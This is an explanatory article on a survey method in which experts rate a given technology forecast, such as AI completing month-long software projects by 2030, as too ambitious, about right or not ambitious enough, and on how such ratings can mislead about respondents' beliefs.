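# Rating technology forecasts as too ambitious, about right or not ambitious enough: how the method works and where it misleads

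## What is a respondent asked to judge?

Technology surveys usually ask experts for forecasts of their own. In a less common kind of question the researcher supplies the forecast and the expert only rates it. An item of this kind might read:

> By the end of 2030, an AI system will carry out a month-long software project without human help.
>
> Is this forecast too ambitious, about right, or not ambitious enough?

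A respondent reads a *forecast statement*, a claim that a stated capability will exist by a stated date, and gives it a *three-option rating* of too ambitious, about right or not ambitious enough. "Too ambitious" means the respondent expects less than the statement describes, or expects it later, and "not ambitious enough" means they expect more, or expect it sooner. The item takes a few seconds to answer, but two people with the same view of the technology can give opposite answers, partly because the statement leaves many details unspecified and partly because "ambitious" has two meanings.

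### Why ask experts, and why hand them a forecast?

Questions like this are a form of *expert elicitation*, which Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, describes as seeking experts' considered judgements on something uncertain in their own field. Experts often give these judgements as a subjective probability distribution, which is a range of possible values with the chance they assign to each. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reserve the method for cases where existing data and models cannot supply the answer, and they note that the same lack of data makes the experts' accuracy hard to check. Morgan warns against treating elicitation as a cheap replacement for research. Its defenders reply that some decisions have to be made before the research can be done. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* makes this argument for health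 policy.

The arrival of a future AI capability is one such case. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) argue that better knowledge of AI timelines, the dates at which AI will reach particular capabilities, would help governments and large organisations make decisions and help researchers in AI safety and governance choose what to work on first. They say interviews and surveys are the most common ways of getting forecasts from experts.

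One reason to ask about a forecast instead of asking for a date is that the forecast is already in circulation, and a researcher may want to know whether the field believes it. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published one very close to the example above. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) says that if the trend of the previous six years continues to the end of the decade, "frontier AI systems will be capable of autonomously carrying out month-long projects". A ministry that might plan around that forecast may have little use for fifty separate dates, but it wants to know whether fifty engineers find the forecast credible and, if not, in which direction they would correct it. Another reason is that many experts have never put a number on the event, and in an interview they may start talking sooner if they have a sentence to react to. The drawback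 is that respondents see the researcher's date before they have thought of one themselves.

### The parts of a forecast statement

The *capability* in the example is carrying out software projects. The *capability threshold* is the level of performance required for the statement to count as true, which here means completing a month-long project without human help. The *target date*, written *d*, is the end of 2030. The last part is the conditions under which the performance must occur, which the example does not specify. A single success in a laboratory might be enough, or AI systems in ordinary firms might have to do such projects routinely.

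Only the target date is fully clear. "Month-long", for example, could refer to the time a human expert needs for a task or the time an AI system runs. METR uses the expert's time, and cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this measures difficulty, not how long the AI runs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) count a month as 167 working hours in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

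Human time and machine time for the same task can differ greatly. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a test from the research group Epoch AI in which AI models rebuild entire programs without access to the original code. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, the model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of roughly 16,000 lines in 14 hours. The researchers estimated that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks, so the job may well be a month-long project in human time. The run that came closest to a month of machine time lasted 19 days, with no human involvement, on one of the test's largest tasks, which no model could complete.

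How much work counts as a month also depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held for long projects, a contractor's month of 167 hours would correspond to about 9 to 33 hours of a maintainer's time.

A respondent also has to decide how often the system must succeed. Kwa and colleagues report the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. At an 80% success rate, the lengths were about five times shorter. They also found that the lengths had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A factor of five is about 2.3 doublings, so on that trend a respondent who requires 80% reliability should expect the milestone some sixteen months later than one who accepts 50%. The literal wording sets a lower bar than either, since "an AI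 system will carry out a month-long software project" is true as soon as one system finishes one project. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on around a third and failed every time on another third. The first month-long success may therefore come on an unusually suitable project, well before AI systems can complete a typical one.

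The conditions can matter even more than the threshold. The MirrorCode tasks have an exact standard of success, because the new program must reproduce the old one's output. Ordinary work seldom has such an exact standard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared company data of this kind with extrapolations from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated task length was 33 times as long as the one he derived for OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap must come from differences in whose hours are counted, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own allowance for ambiguous or unsolvable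 tasks. Still, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about three years if each takes seven months. Naam also claims that performance on real work is improving more slowly than performance on benchmarks.

The content of the project also matters, because a month-long "software project" can mean rebuilding a known program or deciding what to build. METR's most recent tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, include work that calls for judgement. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

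Two engineers in late 2026 could read all of this, agree about every fact, and still give opposite ratings. The first takes the statement to mean one success in a test on a well-specified project. She has good reason to think that the toolkit job already qualifies, four years ahead of the target date, so she answers "not ambitious enough". The second answers "too ambitious" because he takes it to mean reliable work on a firm's own projects, including their half-stated requirements. A researcher who saw only the two ratings would record a deep disagreement about AI, although the engineers disagree only about what the statement means.

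Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that a forecasting target commonly needs to be well specified, so that people can judge unambiguously whether it has come true. They give the example of chess, where the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. Chess had a rating scale that everybody accepted, but there is no such settled measure for long software projects. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours, about a tenth of a working month, were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks, though its full title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

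### Arrival time and the median

Suppose the researcher has settled all this, so that every respondent has the same threshold and conditions in mind. The *arrival time* is then the date on which some AI system first reaches the threshold. A thoughtful respondent will think many dates are possible, some more likely than others. The clearest way to write down this belief is to state, for each year, the probability that the capability will have arrived by then.

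One engineer might answer 10% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2029, 65% by the end of 2030, 80% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2035. The remaining 10% covers arrival after 2035 or not at all. Joined up, these points form a *cumulative probability* curve, which never falls because anything that has arrived by 2028 has also arrived by 2030.

The engineer's curve crosses 50% at the end of 2029, which means she thinks the capability is as likely as not to have arrived by then. This date is the *median* of her beliefs, or her *central date*, written *m*. The median is more convenient here than an average because a person who gives some chance to "never" has no average arrival date.

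The central date alone leaves out a lot, however. A second engineer might give 5% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2029 and 95% by the end of 2030. Both engineers have the same central date, one year before the target date in the example, but the first sees a 35% chance that the statement will turn out false and the second sees 5%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, objects to reports that give only the median year, for much the same reason. He reanalysed the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a large survey of AI researchers, and drew a combined curve for when it becomes feasible to automate all human tasks or occupations. The curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. A report that gave only 2073 would leave out the 55-year gap between the 20% and 80% points.

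Other question formats use different parts of such a curve. A yes/no question asks whether an AI system will carry out the month-long project by the end of 2030. A probability question asks how likely this is by the same date, and the first engineer would answer 65%. A date question sets a probability, such as 50%, and asks when the event will reach it, and she would answer the end of 2029. The three-option rating asks for neither a probability nor a date, and it does not specify which feature of her curve she should use or how far off a forecast can be and still count as "about right".

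### Two senses of "ambitious"

The word "ambitious" can describe a prediction that a great deal will happen, or that it will happen early. It can also describe a goal that is hard to reach, often with some praise, as when campaigners call for a more ambitious climate target. The three-option rating depends on respondents using the first sense, because only that sense bears on when they expect the capability to arrive.

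The same statement can get a different rating as a target than as a prediction. Suppose a software company adopts the example as a target for its research team. A manager who gives it a 30% chance may call it about right, since a target that the team was certain to meet wouldn't challenge them. If the manager judges it as a prediction, the natural answer is "too ambitious", because the manager expects it to fail.

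Respondents may also judge whether the predicted outcome is desirable. A programmer may expect AI to do month-long projects by 2028 and dread it. "Not ambitious enough" would be her accurate answer, but she may avoid it because it sounds like a request to hurry. Someone who thinks developing such AI is reckless could choose "too ambitious" in protest, even while expecting it to succeed ahead of schedule. METR's sentence about month-long projects was plainly a prediction, because it extended a trend and the same passage mentioned enormous potential risks as well as benefits. This is harder for respondents to see when a researcher quotes such a sentence without its context and asks how ambitious it is.

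### Too early, too much, or both

Even in the predictive sense, "too ambitious" can mean that the date is too early or that the threshold is too high. A respondent might give this rating to a forecast of month-long projects by 2030 because they expect such projects in 2032, or because they expect only week-long projects by 2030.

Changing a forecast's date and changing its task length may express the same belief. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *T* months, then a threshold *k* times as long arrives *T* × log₂ *k* months later. A working month of 167 hours is about 4.2 times a working week of 40, or roughly two doublings. At seven months per doubling, the month-long project comes about fourteen months after the week-long one. A respondent who holds this view and expects the month-long project in February 2032 should expect the week-long one around the end of 2030,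 and can correct the statement by changing either the date or the task length.

Other respondents object to the threshold. Someone may believe that software projects of any size will always need a person to settle what the client wants. That respondent puts most of the probability on "never", so moving the target date to 2040 would hardly change the rating. They object to the words "without human help", and might give a quite different rating to a statement that allowed a weekly meeting with the client. A third person may object to both the threshold and the date, and expect even the version with weekly meetings to come true only after 2030.

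A forecast can miss on the low side in the same two ways. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete, with 50% success, by the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours of human work, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best measured model at the time was at about five hours. Within weeks a new model was measured at about 12, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She changed her mind because of the pace of progress, since 12 hours was still only half her median and the measurement was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She had fixed the date in advance and forecast the task length, so she now thought the task length was not ambitious enough.

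## Who has used questions of this kind?

Few researchers seem to have asked experts this kind of question. No major survey of AI timelines appears to have offered the answers "too ambitious", "about right" and "not ambitious enough", or close variants such as "too optimistic, realistic, too pessimistic" or "too early, about right, too late". ESPAI, led by AI Impacts, which reports 2,778 responses in 2023, uses probability and date questions instead. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, does show experts ready-made scenarios, but they weigh several against one another.

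The format is therefore known mainly through similar types of question. Some share its wording and others its use of a ready-made, dated forecast. They differ most in what respondents compare. Respondents giving a three-option rating compare the target date with a date of their own, and few of the similar questions require exactly that comparison.

### Rating the European Union's targets

The closest match in wording is a survey question about Europe 2020, the ten-year strategy that the European Union adopted in 2010 with numerical targets for jobs, energy, research, education and poverty. The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 79* (2013) asked 26,605 residents of the 27 member states, in face-to-face interviews, what they thought of these targets. "About right" was the most common answer for each of the eight targets. It drew 59% for raising energy efficiency by 20% by 2020, and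 47% for giving at least 40% of the younger generation a degree or diploma. The other answers evidently concerned too much or too little ambition, since European Sources Online (2012) summarised an earlier round as showing that Europeans found the targets "at the right level of ambition".

That is nearly a three-option rating, with a stated level, often a date, and "about right" in the middle. But the statements were goals rather than forecasts, and the report shows how easily the two senses of "ambitious" are confused. It calls the targets with the highest ratings the most "credible", which sounds like a judgement of whether they will be met, and then says that around half of Europeans find two others "reasonable", which sounds more like approval.

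The answers also varied little. The results for all eight targets fell within 12 percentage points of one another, even though the targets covered matters as different as poverty and greenhouse gases, and no figure had moved by more than a point since the previous autumn. The percentages don't show whether Europeans had settled views and liked all the targets about equally, or whether many chose the middle answer as the safest without knowing enough to judge. Few people know, for example, whether 3% of a year's wealth is a lot to spend on research.

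### Ready-made forecasts put to experts

The Pew Internet Project and Elon University have surveyed experts about technology predictions with target dates. Their 2004 survey, described in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, drew 1,286 responses from technology experts and social analysts, about half of whom had been online before 1993. Respondents could agree with, disagree with or challenge each prediction, then explain their answer in writing. Only 32% agreed that online voting would be secure and widespread by 2014, while half disagreed with or challenged the prediction. In a later survey in the series, respondents marked scenarios for 2020 "mostly agree" or "mostly disagree".

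Disagreeing with the voting prediction is roughly equivalent to rating it "too ambitious". Agreeing could mean either of the other two ratings, because an expert who expected secure online voting in 2013 and one who expected it in 2006 would both agree. On the three-option scale, the second expert could choose "not ambitious enough".

Pew also learned that experts often accept one part of a prediction and reject another. One item said that by 2014 the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and that this would increase trust in society. Many respondents believed the first part but not the second, which was clear from their written comments but would not have shown in a rating alone. Pew considered the comments the most interesting product of the survey. It had written the predictions to provoke reactions, without necessarily believing them. This approach works better for collecting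 arguments than for finding out whether experts in a field believe a forecast already in circulation.

The Foresight Institute's *IEEE Fellows make nanotechnology timing predictions* describes a survey in which Fellows of the IEEE, an engineers' association, first judged whether a development was likely, unlikely or had equal chances, and then chose a range of years. For the commercial use of nanoelectromechanical systems, which are machines with parts a few billionths of a metre across, 57.7% answered "likely", 26.9% "equal chances" and 11.5% "unlikely". On timing, 55.2% chose 11 to 20 years and 27.6% chose ten years or less. "Equal chances" means a probability of about 50%, while "about right" has no such definite meaning. The two questions may still have affected each other. The survey was supposed to look up to fifty years ahead, and Foresight's commentator found some of the answers too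 conservative for so long a period. She wondered whether the question about dates had led the engineers to think only about the next twenty years.

Other surveys ask respondents to fill in the date. MIT IDE's *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results* (2017), which had 140 responses, included the item "50% of highway miles will be driven by self-driving vehicles by:". The median answer was 2030, and five people answered "Later/Never". Another item said that computers would account for most of the energy used in the United States. Its median was also 2030, but 40 people answered "Later/Never". If the survey had given 2030 as the date for the energy item and asked for one of the three ratings, those 40 would presumably have chosen "too ambitious", and so might someone who expected the milestone in 2035. The ratings would not have shown which of them expected only a short delay.

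In a *Delphi survey*, experts answer in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran an early and influential one at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and published it in 1964 as *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. It covered six subjects, including automation and space travel. Panellists gave dates for future developments, saw the group's date, and could then give reasons for an earlier or later one. A panellist who argues for a later date is in effect calling the group's forecast too ambitious. Unlike someone answering a three-option rating question, though, the panellist gives a date before seeing anyone else's, and then judges a forecast made by colleagues rather than by the researcher. The method also collects the reason for each objection, so a reader can tell whether the panellist knows of a technical obstacle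 or has just read the item differently.

### Verdicts after the event

Experts have also judged existing forecasts once they fell due. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) collected 637 such assessments from ten experts. Four to ten of them judged each forecast, and they could skip those outside their fields. Old forecasts seldom include a definition of success, so the study had to set a threshold. It took "in 2020, we expect technology X" to mean that by 2020 somebody would have built an actual system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations, which is level 8 on a standard scale of technological readiness. It also had to consider how to treat a forecast that a technology would perform two functions when it performed only one. The study could fix its reading of the forecasts for all ten assessors at once, whereas a three-option rating leaves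 these problems to each respondent.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* uses almost the same three categories as the rating. Its writer went back to the first ESPAI, in which 352 researchers had forecast 32 AI milestones, and asked whether they had underestimated progress, over-hyped it or got it "just right". He concluded that, overall, they had got it "just right". The researchers had given numerical forecasts, and the writer chose among the categories six years later, after seeing the outcomes. His verdict is therefore about the accuracy of the forecasts, whereas an expert who gives the same rating before the target date is only stating a belief.

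### Prices and puddings

Business surveys that ask firms whether prices will rise, stay the same or fall are not about technology, but their logic is the closest to that of the rating. A manager who answers "rise" has compared the price she expects with today's price, much as an engineer compares his central date with the target date, and neither has to state a number. Economists have developed ways to convert the share of firms giving each answer into an average expectation. One important difference is that the manager can look up today's price, while the target date is somebody's claim about the future and may influence the respondent's judgment of it.

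Food companies use a similar scale to measure what people like. A taster tries a pudding and says whether it is too sweet, not sweet enough or "just about right", often with two degrees on each side. If most tasters who object find it too sweet, the company knows to try less sugar. A forecast rating likewise shows in which direction people would correct the forecast. But the taster compares the pudding with the one she would like, so nobody can tell her she is mistaken, and no later event will reveal the right sweetness.

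### Is AI developing too fast?

Readers could easily mistake opinion polls on the pace of AI for forecast ratings. In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Earlier that year, YouGov (2026) and Pew Research Center, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), found similar majorities.

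Respondents who answer "too fast" are comparing the pace of AI with the pace they would approve of, not saying when they think anything will happen. One man interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, a truck driver from Minnesota, feared for his job and could picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. Someone with the same fear who expects such trucks by 2028 might well tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, but their accurate rating of a forecast of driverless freight by 2030 would be "not ambitious enough". Someone who considers the whole industry a reckless waste of money that will never produce a driverless truck might also answer "too fast", but would call the same forecast too ambitious. So the 64% cannot be read as a majority who find AI forecasts too ambitious, or as a majority who expect AI sooner than forecast.

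A poll can ask about people's own expectations instead of a forecast. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults whether AI development was moving faster than they had expected, not as fast, or about as fast.

| Poll, 2026 | What respondents compared the pace with | Too fast, or faster | About right, or as expected | Too slow, or slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
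| Pew Research Center, February | The pace they would approve of | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | The pace they had expected | 51% | 38% | 8% |
| YouGov, May | The pace they would approve of | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September | The pace they would approve of | 64% | 27% | 8% |

In Pew's poll another 16% were not sure.

Quinnipiac's question is closer to a forecast rating, because people who answer "faster than I expected" are in effect saying that their earlier forecast was not ambitious enough. Cotra judged her own forecast of task lengths the same way, but she had written it down. Most of the public never made a forecast, and people who did may misremember it. The question also isn't tied to a particular capability or date. Someone who expected little from AI in 2022 and has been astonished since may still think AI is decades away from completing month-long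 software projects.

If politics affects approval more than it affects expectations, the parties should differ more on questions about approval. In the AP-NORC poll, which asked about approval, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too quickly", a gap of 22 points. Quinnipiac asked about expectations and found a gap of seven points, with 58% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans surprised by the speed. But YouGov also asked about approval and found a gap of only nine points, so the polls are weak evidence on this point. The reason to keep the two questions separate is that they measure different things.

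### When the analyst does the sorting

Interviewers can also sort people's opinions into three groups without asking them to rate a forecast. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities open-ended questions, including how far AI would automate their own work over the next five years. Owen then sorted their replies by outlook, with "optimistic" meaning that they expected a lot of automation, whether or not they would welcome it. Two were extremely optimistic. They predicted that AI agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two were pessimistic and expected better coding assistants with only a modest effect on research. The other four were in between and expected helpful assistants but little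 full automation.

Owen's method preserves much of the detail that a rating discards. A reader can see that one pessimist doubted whether predicting the next word in a text could ever lead to real research ability, and that most participants had low confidence in their predictions. But Owen chose the boundaries between groups, and another analyst might have chosen different ones.

The groups also describe the researchers relative to one another, not to a fixed forecast, so the even split of two, four and two doesn't show how the eight would have rated a particular statement. Suppose Owen had shown them all a statement that AI agents would carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions by August 2029. The two extreme optimists had predicted this, so they would probably have called it about right. The four in the middle saw little potential for full automation, so they and the two pessimists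 would probably have called it too ambitious. This fits with another part of the interviews, in which six of the eight doubted that AI would soon be able to do the kind of test tasks Owen described, such as fixing a difficult bug in a machine-learning program. If the statement had been weaker, for example that AI coding assistants would be somewhat more useful by 2029, perhaps none of the eight would have called it too ambitious.

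## What does each answer say about the respondent's beliefs?

In a three-option rating, unlike in Owen's interviews, each respondent decides where the boundaries between the answers lie. Das, Dominitz and van Soest (1998), in *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes*, point out the same problem in surveys that ask households whether their income will decrease, remain the same or increase. The question doesn't define how large a change counts as an increase, so each person decides and never reports the decision. To infer a belief from a rating, a researcher therefore has to assume a rule for how people choose their answers.

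### The basic rule

Under the simplest rule, the respondent compares their central date *m* with the target date *d* and allows a *tolerance band* of δ on either side of the target.

- If *m* is later than *d* + δ, the answer is "too ambitious".
- If *m* is earlier than *d* − δ, the answer is "not ambitious enough".
- Otherwise the answer is "about right".

Suppose the target date is the end of 2030 and δ is one year. An engineer whose central date is mid-2033 answers "too ambitious", and one whose central date is mid-2028 answers "not ambitious enough". Anyone with a central date between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031 answers "about right".

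Economists use much the same rule for surveys of inflation. *An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method* (Henzel and Wollmershäuser, 2005) applies it to the Ifo World Economic Survey, in which about 1,100 experts in 90 countries say whether they expect the inflation rate to be higher, about the same or lower in six months.

Nobody appears to have measured the tolerance band for technology forecasts, but Henzel and Wollmershäuser measured it for inflation. In July 2004 they asked the experts how far the expected rate would have to move from the current one before they would mark "higher" or "lower", and 437 replied. The lines fitted to the usable replies imply that at 2% inflation a typical expert had to expect a rise of nearly 0.6 percentage points to mark "higher", or a fall of 0.5 to mark "lower". At 10% inflation the thresholds were about 1.8 and 1.6 points. They link this widening to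 a law from the psychology of perception, by which people need a bigger change to notice a difference when the starting level is higher. If something similar holds for dates, which it may not, a respondent might tolerate an error of one year in a forecast for 2030 and of five years in a forecast for 2060.

Using a single δ for both sides is also a simplification. Only about 60% of the experts gave a band of equal width above and below the current rate. Roughly one in six of those who replied gave either a band with no width or two thresholds on the same side of the current rate, which makes no sense under the rule. These were economists describing how they fill in a form they receive four times a year, so there is little reason to expect an engineer to know their own δ for a question they have never seen.

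### A rule based on probability

A respondent may judge how likely a forecast is to come true by its target date, without thinking of a central date. If the forecast is that AI will carry out month-long software projects by the end of 2030, her answer depends on *p*, the probability she gives to this happening by then, and on two cut-offs. With cut-offs of 25% and 75%, for example, she answers "too ambitious" if *p* is below 25%, "not ambitious enough" if it is above 75%, and "about right" in between.

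A central date later than *d* means that *p* is below 50%, so the two rules would always produce the same answer if people allowed no margin. They can give different answers because one rule's margin is a number of years and the other's is a range of probabilities.

Das and colleagues discuss a yes/no version of the probability rule, which they take from the economist Charles Manski. A household says "yes, we will buy a car next year" if it thinks the chance is at least 50%. If every household in a group correctly puts the chance at 40%, all of them answer "no", but about 40% of them then buy a car. Similarly, fifty engineers who each give a forecast a 40% chance could all call it too ambitious, provided that their lower cut-offs are above 40%.

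The cut-offs need not lie at equal distances from 50%, because people may mind some errors more than others. Das and colleagues explain that a person who wants to keep the size of their error small, and minds errors in both directions equally, should go by the median. A person who minds one direction more should go by a different point on their curve. For example, an official who has to prepare for a new capability, and would much rather be ready too soon than too late, might judge forecasts against the date by which he sees a 20% chance of arrival. He could then call a 2030 forecast "about right" while thinking it will probably fail.

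### Two people who expect 2034

Imagine two respondents whose central date is the end of 2034. Each one's beliefs follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, whose spread is its standard deviation σ. The first respondent has a standard deviation of 1.5 years and the second of 8 years. The probability that each gives to arrival by the target date is

*p* = Φ((*d* − *m*) / σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations from its centre. The target date, the end of 2030, is four years before both central dates. For the first respondent that is 2.67 standard deviations, and *p* is about 0.4%. For the second it is half a standard deviation, and *p* is about 31%.

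Under the basic rule, both answer "too ambitious" unless their tolerance bands extend to four years, even though the first considers the forecast almost impossible and the second gives it nearly a one-in-three chance. A ministry that stopped preparing for 2030 because the second respondent answered "too ambitious" would have misunderstood him badly. The rating shows the direction of a person's disagreement with the forecast, but not how confident they are.

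Under the probability rule, with cut-offs of 25% and 75%, the first respondent still answers "too ambitious", but the second now answers "about right". Researchers usually don't know which rule people followed, so when two ratings differ, the cause may be different central dates or only different amounts of uncertainty.

A disagreement from November 2026 shows how little we can learn about someone's beliefs from a rating alone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance below 50%, "but not so far under", and wrote that without a slowdown he would be surprised not to see something close to such a system by the end of 2028. His central date therefore seems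 to fall in 2028. If he rated the statement that this AI will exist by the end of 2027, he would answer "too ambitious" if he allowed an error of a few weeks and "about right" if he allowed a year. The first answer would group him with people who expect nothing of the kind for decades, although he also wrote that anyone who sees no real chance of superintelligence in 2027 is making a clear mistake.

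### Is 2030 a deadline or a best guess?

So far we have compared the target date with the respondent's own central date, but "by 2030" can also be a deadline. Hirasawa (2014), in *The Temporal Meaning of the English Preposition By*, argues that a speaker who says "by" a certain time asserts that something is the case at that time. On this reading, the forecast is true whether the capability arrives in 2027 or in December 2030, and false if it arrives later. If 2030 is instead the forecaster's best guess of when the capability will arrive, the forecast can be wrong by being too early or too late.

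Suppose a forecast says a technology will arrive by the end of 2030, and a respondent is 90% sure that it will. If her beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, her central date is about the middle of 2028. With these same beliefs, she could give two different answers, depending on how she reads the forecast. If she reads it as a claim that the technology will arrive by the end of 2030, which she thinks is very likely to be true, she answers "about right". If she reads it as a best guess of the arrival date, she answers "not ambitious enough", because it is about two and a half years later than her own.

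Both readings are reasonable. The word "by" suggests a claim, but the answer "not ambitious enough" makes more sense for a best guess, since a claim cannot be too true. People who read the statement as a claim have little use for that answer, except perhaps to say that the claim is trivial. For them, "about right" can mean anything from fairly likely to certain, so the researcher can infer only that these respondents' central date is probably not much later than the target.

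The same difficulty affects forecasts that people volunteer. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 public predictions about human-level AI, many of them loosely worded. Someone who thought such AI likely by 2020 would also say yes if asked whether it was likely by 2060, and would then be recorded as predicting 2060. AI Impacts therefore recorded the earliest date from which each statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not, and the median of these dates was 2037. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had analysed the collection earlier, instead converted each statement into an estimate of the person's median date. Their method gives 2030 for the revised collection. AI Impacts doubts that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" mean dates fifty years apart, as that method might imply.

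Even respondents who take 2030 as a best guess may compare it with something other than their central date. Real beliefs about AI timing are seldom symmetrical, because a capability can arrive only a few years earlier than expected but many decades later. Adamczewski reports that researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The gap between the 50% and 90% answers is twice as long as the gap between the 10% and 50% answers. (The example is only an approximation, because a bell curve has no such tail and the second 2034 respondent's curve puts 16% of its probability before the end of 2026.) When beliefs have a long tail into the future, the most likely date usually comes before the median, and the average comes after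 it.

Journalists have confused a forecaster's most likely year with the median. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* on its most likely year, not its median. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for later comparing that year with the group's new medians and so misreporting how far its views had moved. One member, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a median of 2028 when the scenario appeared, and he had moved it to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Measuring from 2027 makes the change look about a year larger than it was. In April 2025 Kokotajlo could have called a 2027 forecast "about right" by his most likely year, or "too ambitious" by his median if he allowed only a few months either way.

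Engineers may judge a forecast by a third kind of date, the one on which the capability would arrive if all went well. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, asked people what they meant when they estimated the hours a software job would take. About 37% meant the hours they would need if no major problem arose, 27% meant the most likely number and only 5% meant the median. *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, by Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, found that textbooks and research papers often use "effort estimate" without saying what it means. Estimating one's own work is different from predicting a whole field's progress, but if technologists carry the habit over, many of them will answer "too ambitious" less often than the basic rule predicts.

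### What "about right" can mean

Under the basic rule, "too ambitious" and "not ambitious enough" show whether the respondent's central date is after or before the target. "About right" doesn't show this, and the researcher doesn't know how wide a range of dates it covers. The respondent may have thought about the matter and arrived at almost the same date, may expect 2034 but regard four years as a small error in a technology forecast, or may be 90% sure of arrival by 2030 and read the statement as a claim.

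An "about right" answer may also come from someone who has no opinion and finds the middle answer less embarrassing than "don't know". Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) found in *Middle Alternatives Revisited* that most Britons who chose a "neither/nor" answer on three obscure issues had no opinion on them. But "about right" states a position, unlike "neither/nor", so it may attract fewer such people.

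An expert can answer "about right" while thinking that the forecast's date is very likely wrong. Suppose the forecast is for the end of 2030, and a respondent's median date is the same, with a standard deviation of 8 years and a tolerance of one year. She gives a 45% chance to arrival before the end of 2029, a 45% chance to arrival after the end of 2031 and only 10% to the two years between. Under the basic rule she answers "about right", because her median lies in the middle of the band. But if she picks the answer most likely to be correct, as Das and colleagues suggest some people do, "about right" is the worst of the three. They also describe a model by the economists John Carlson and Michael Parkin, in which people choose an answer only if it has at least a 50% chance of being correct. Under that model she would say "don't know", if the questionnaire included that option.

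### People who think it may never happen

The basic rule can handle respondents who doubt that a capability will ever arrive, if "never" counts as later than every date. If a respondent gives "never" a 60% chance, their cumulative curve levels off at 40%, short of 50%. They have no central date in the ordinary sense, so *m* can be treated as infinitely late, and they answer "too ambitious" whether the target date is 2030 or 2130. Under the probability rule with a lower cut-off of 25%, however, the same person answers "about right" once the target date is late enough for their curve to have passed 25%.

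Smaller doubts about whether the capability will ever arrive also affect the rating. Suppose someone gives "never" a 45% chance and, if the capability does arrive, expects the date to follow a bell curve centred on the end of 2030, with a standard deviation of three years. Her probability of arrival by the end of 2030 is half of 55%, or 27.5%. Her cumulative curve reaches 50% only at the end of 2034, so she has the same central date as the two respondents in the earlier example and gives the same rating. Yet she accepts 2030 as the central date if the capability is possible, and doubts only that it is. If her doubt rose from 45% to just over 50%, her central date would jump from 2034 to never, although her beliefs would hardly have changed.

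Some AI researchers do have doubts this strong, at least about the most demanding milestones. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people within fifty years, and at least 15% of those who answered put the chance at zero. Adamczewski extended each respondent's answers into a full probability curve, and a sizeable minority of the curves were still low in 2500.

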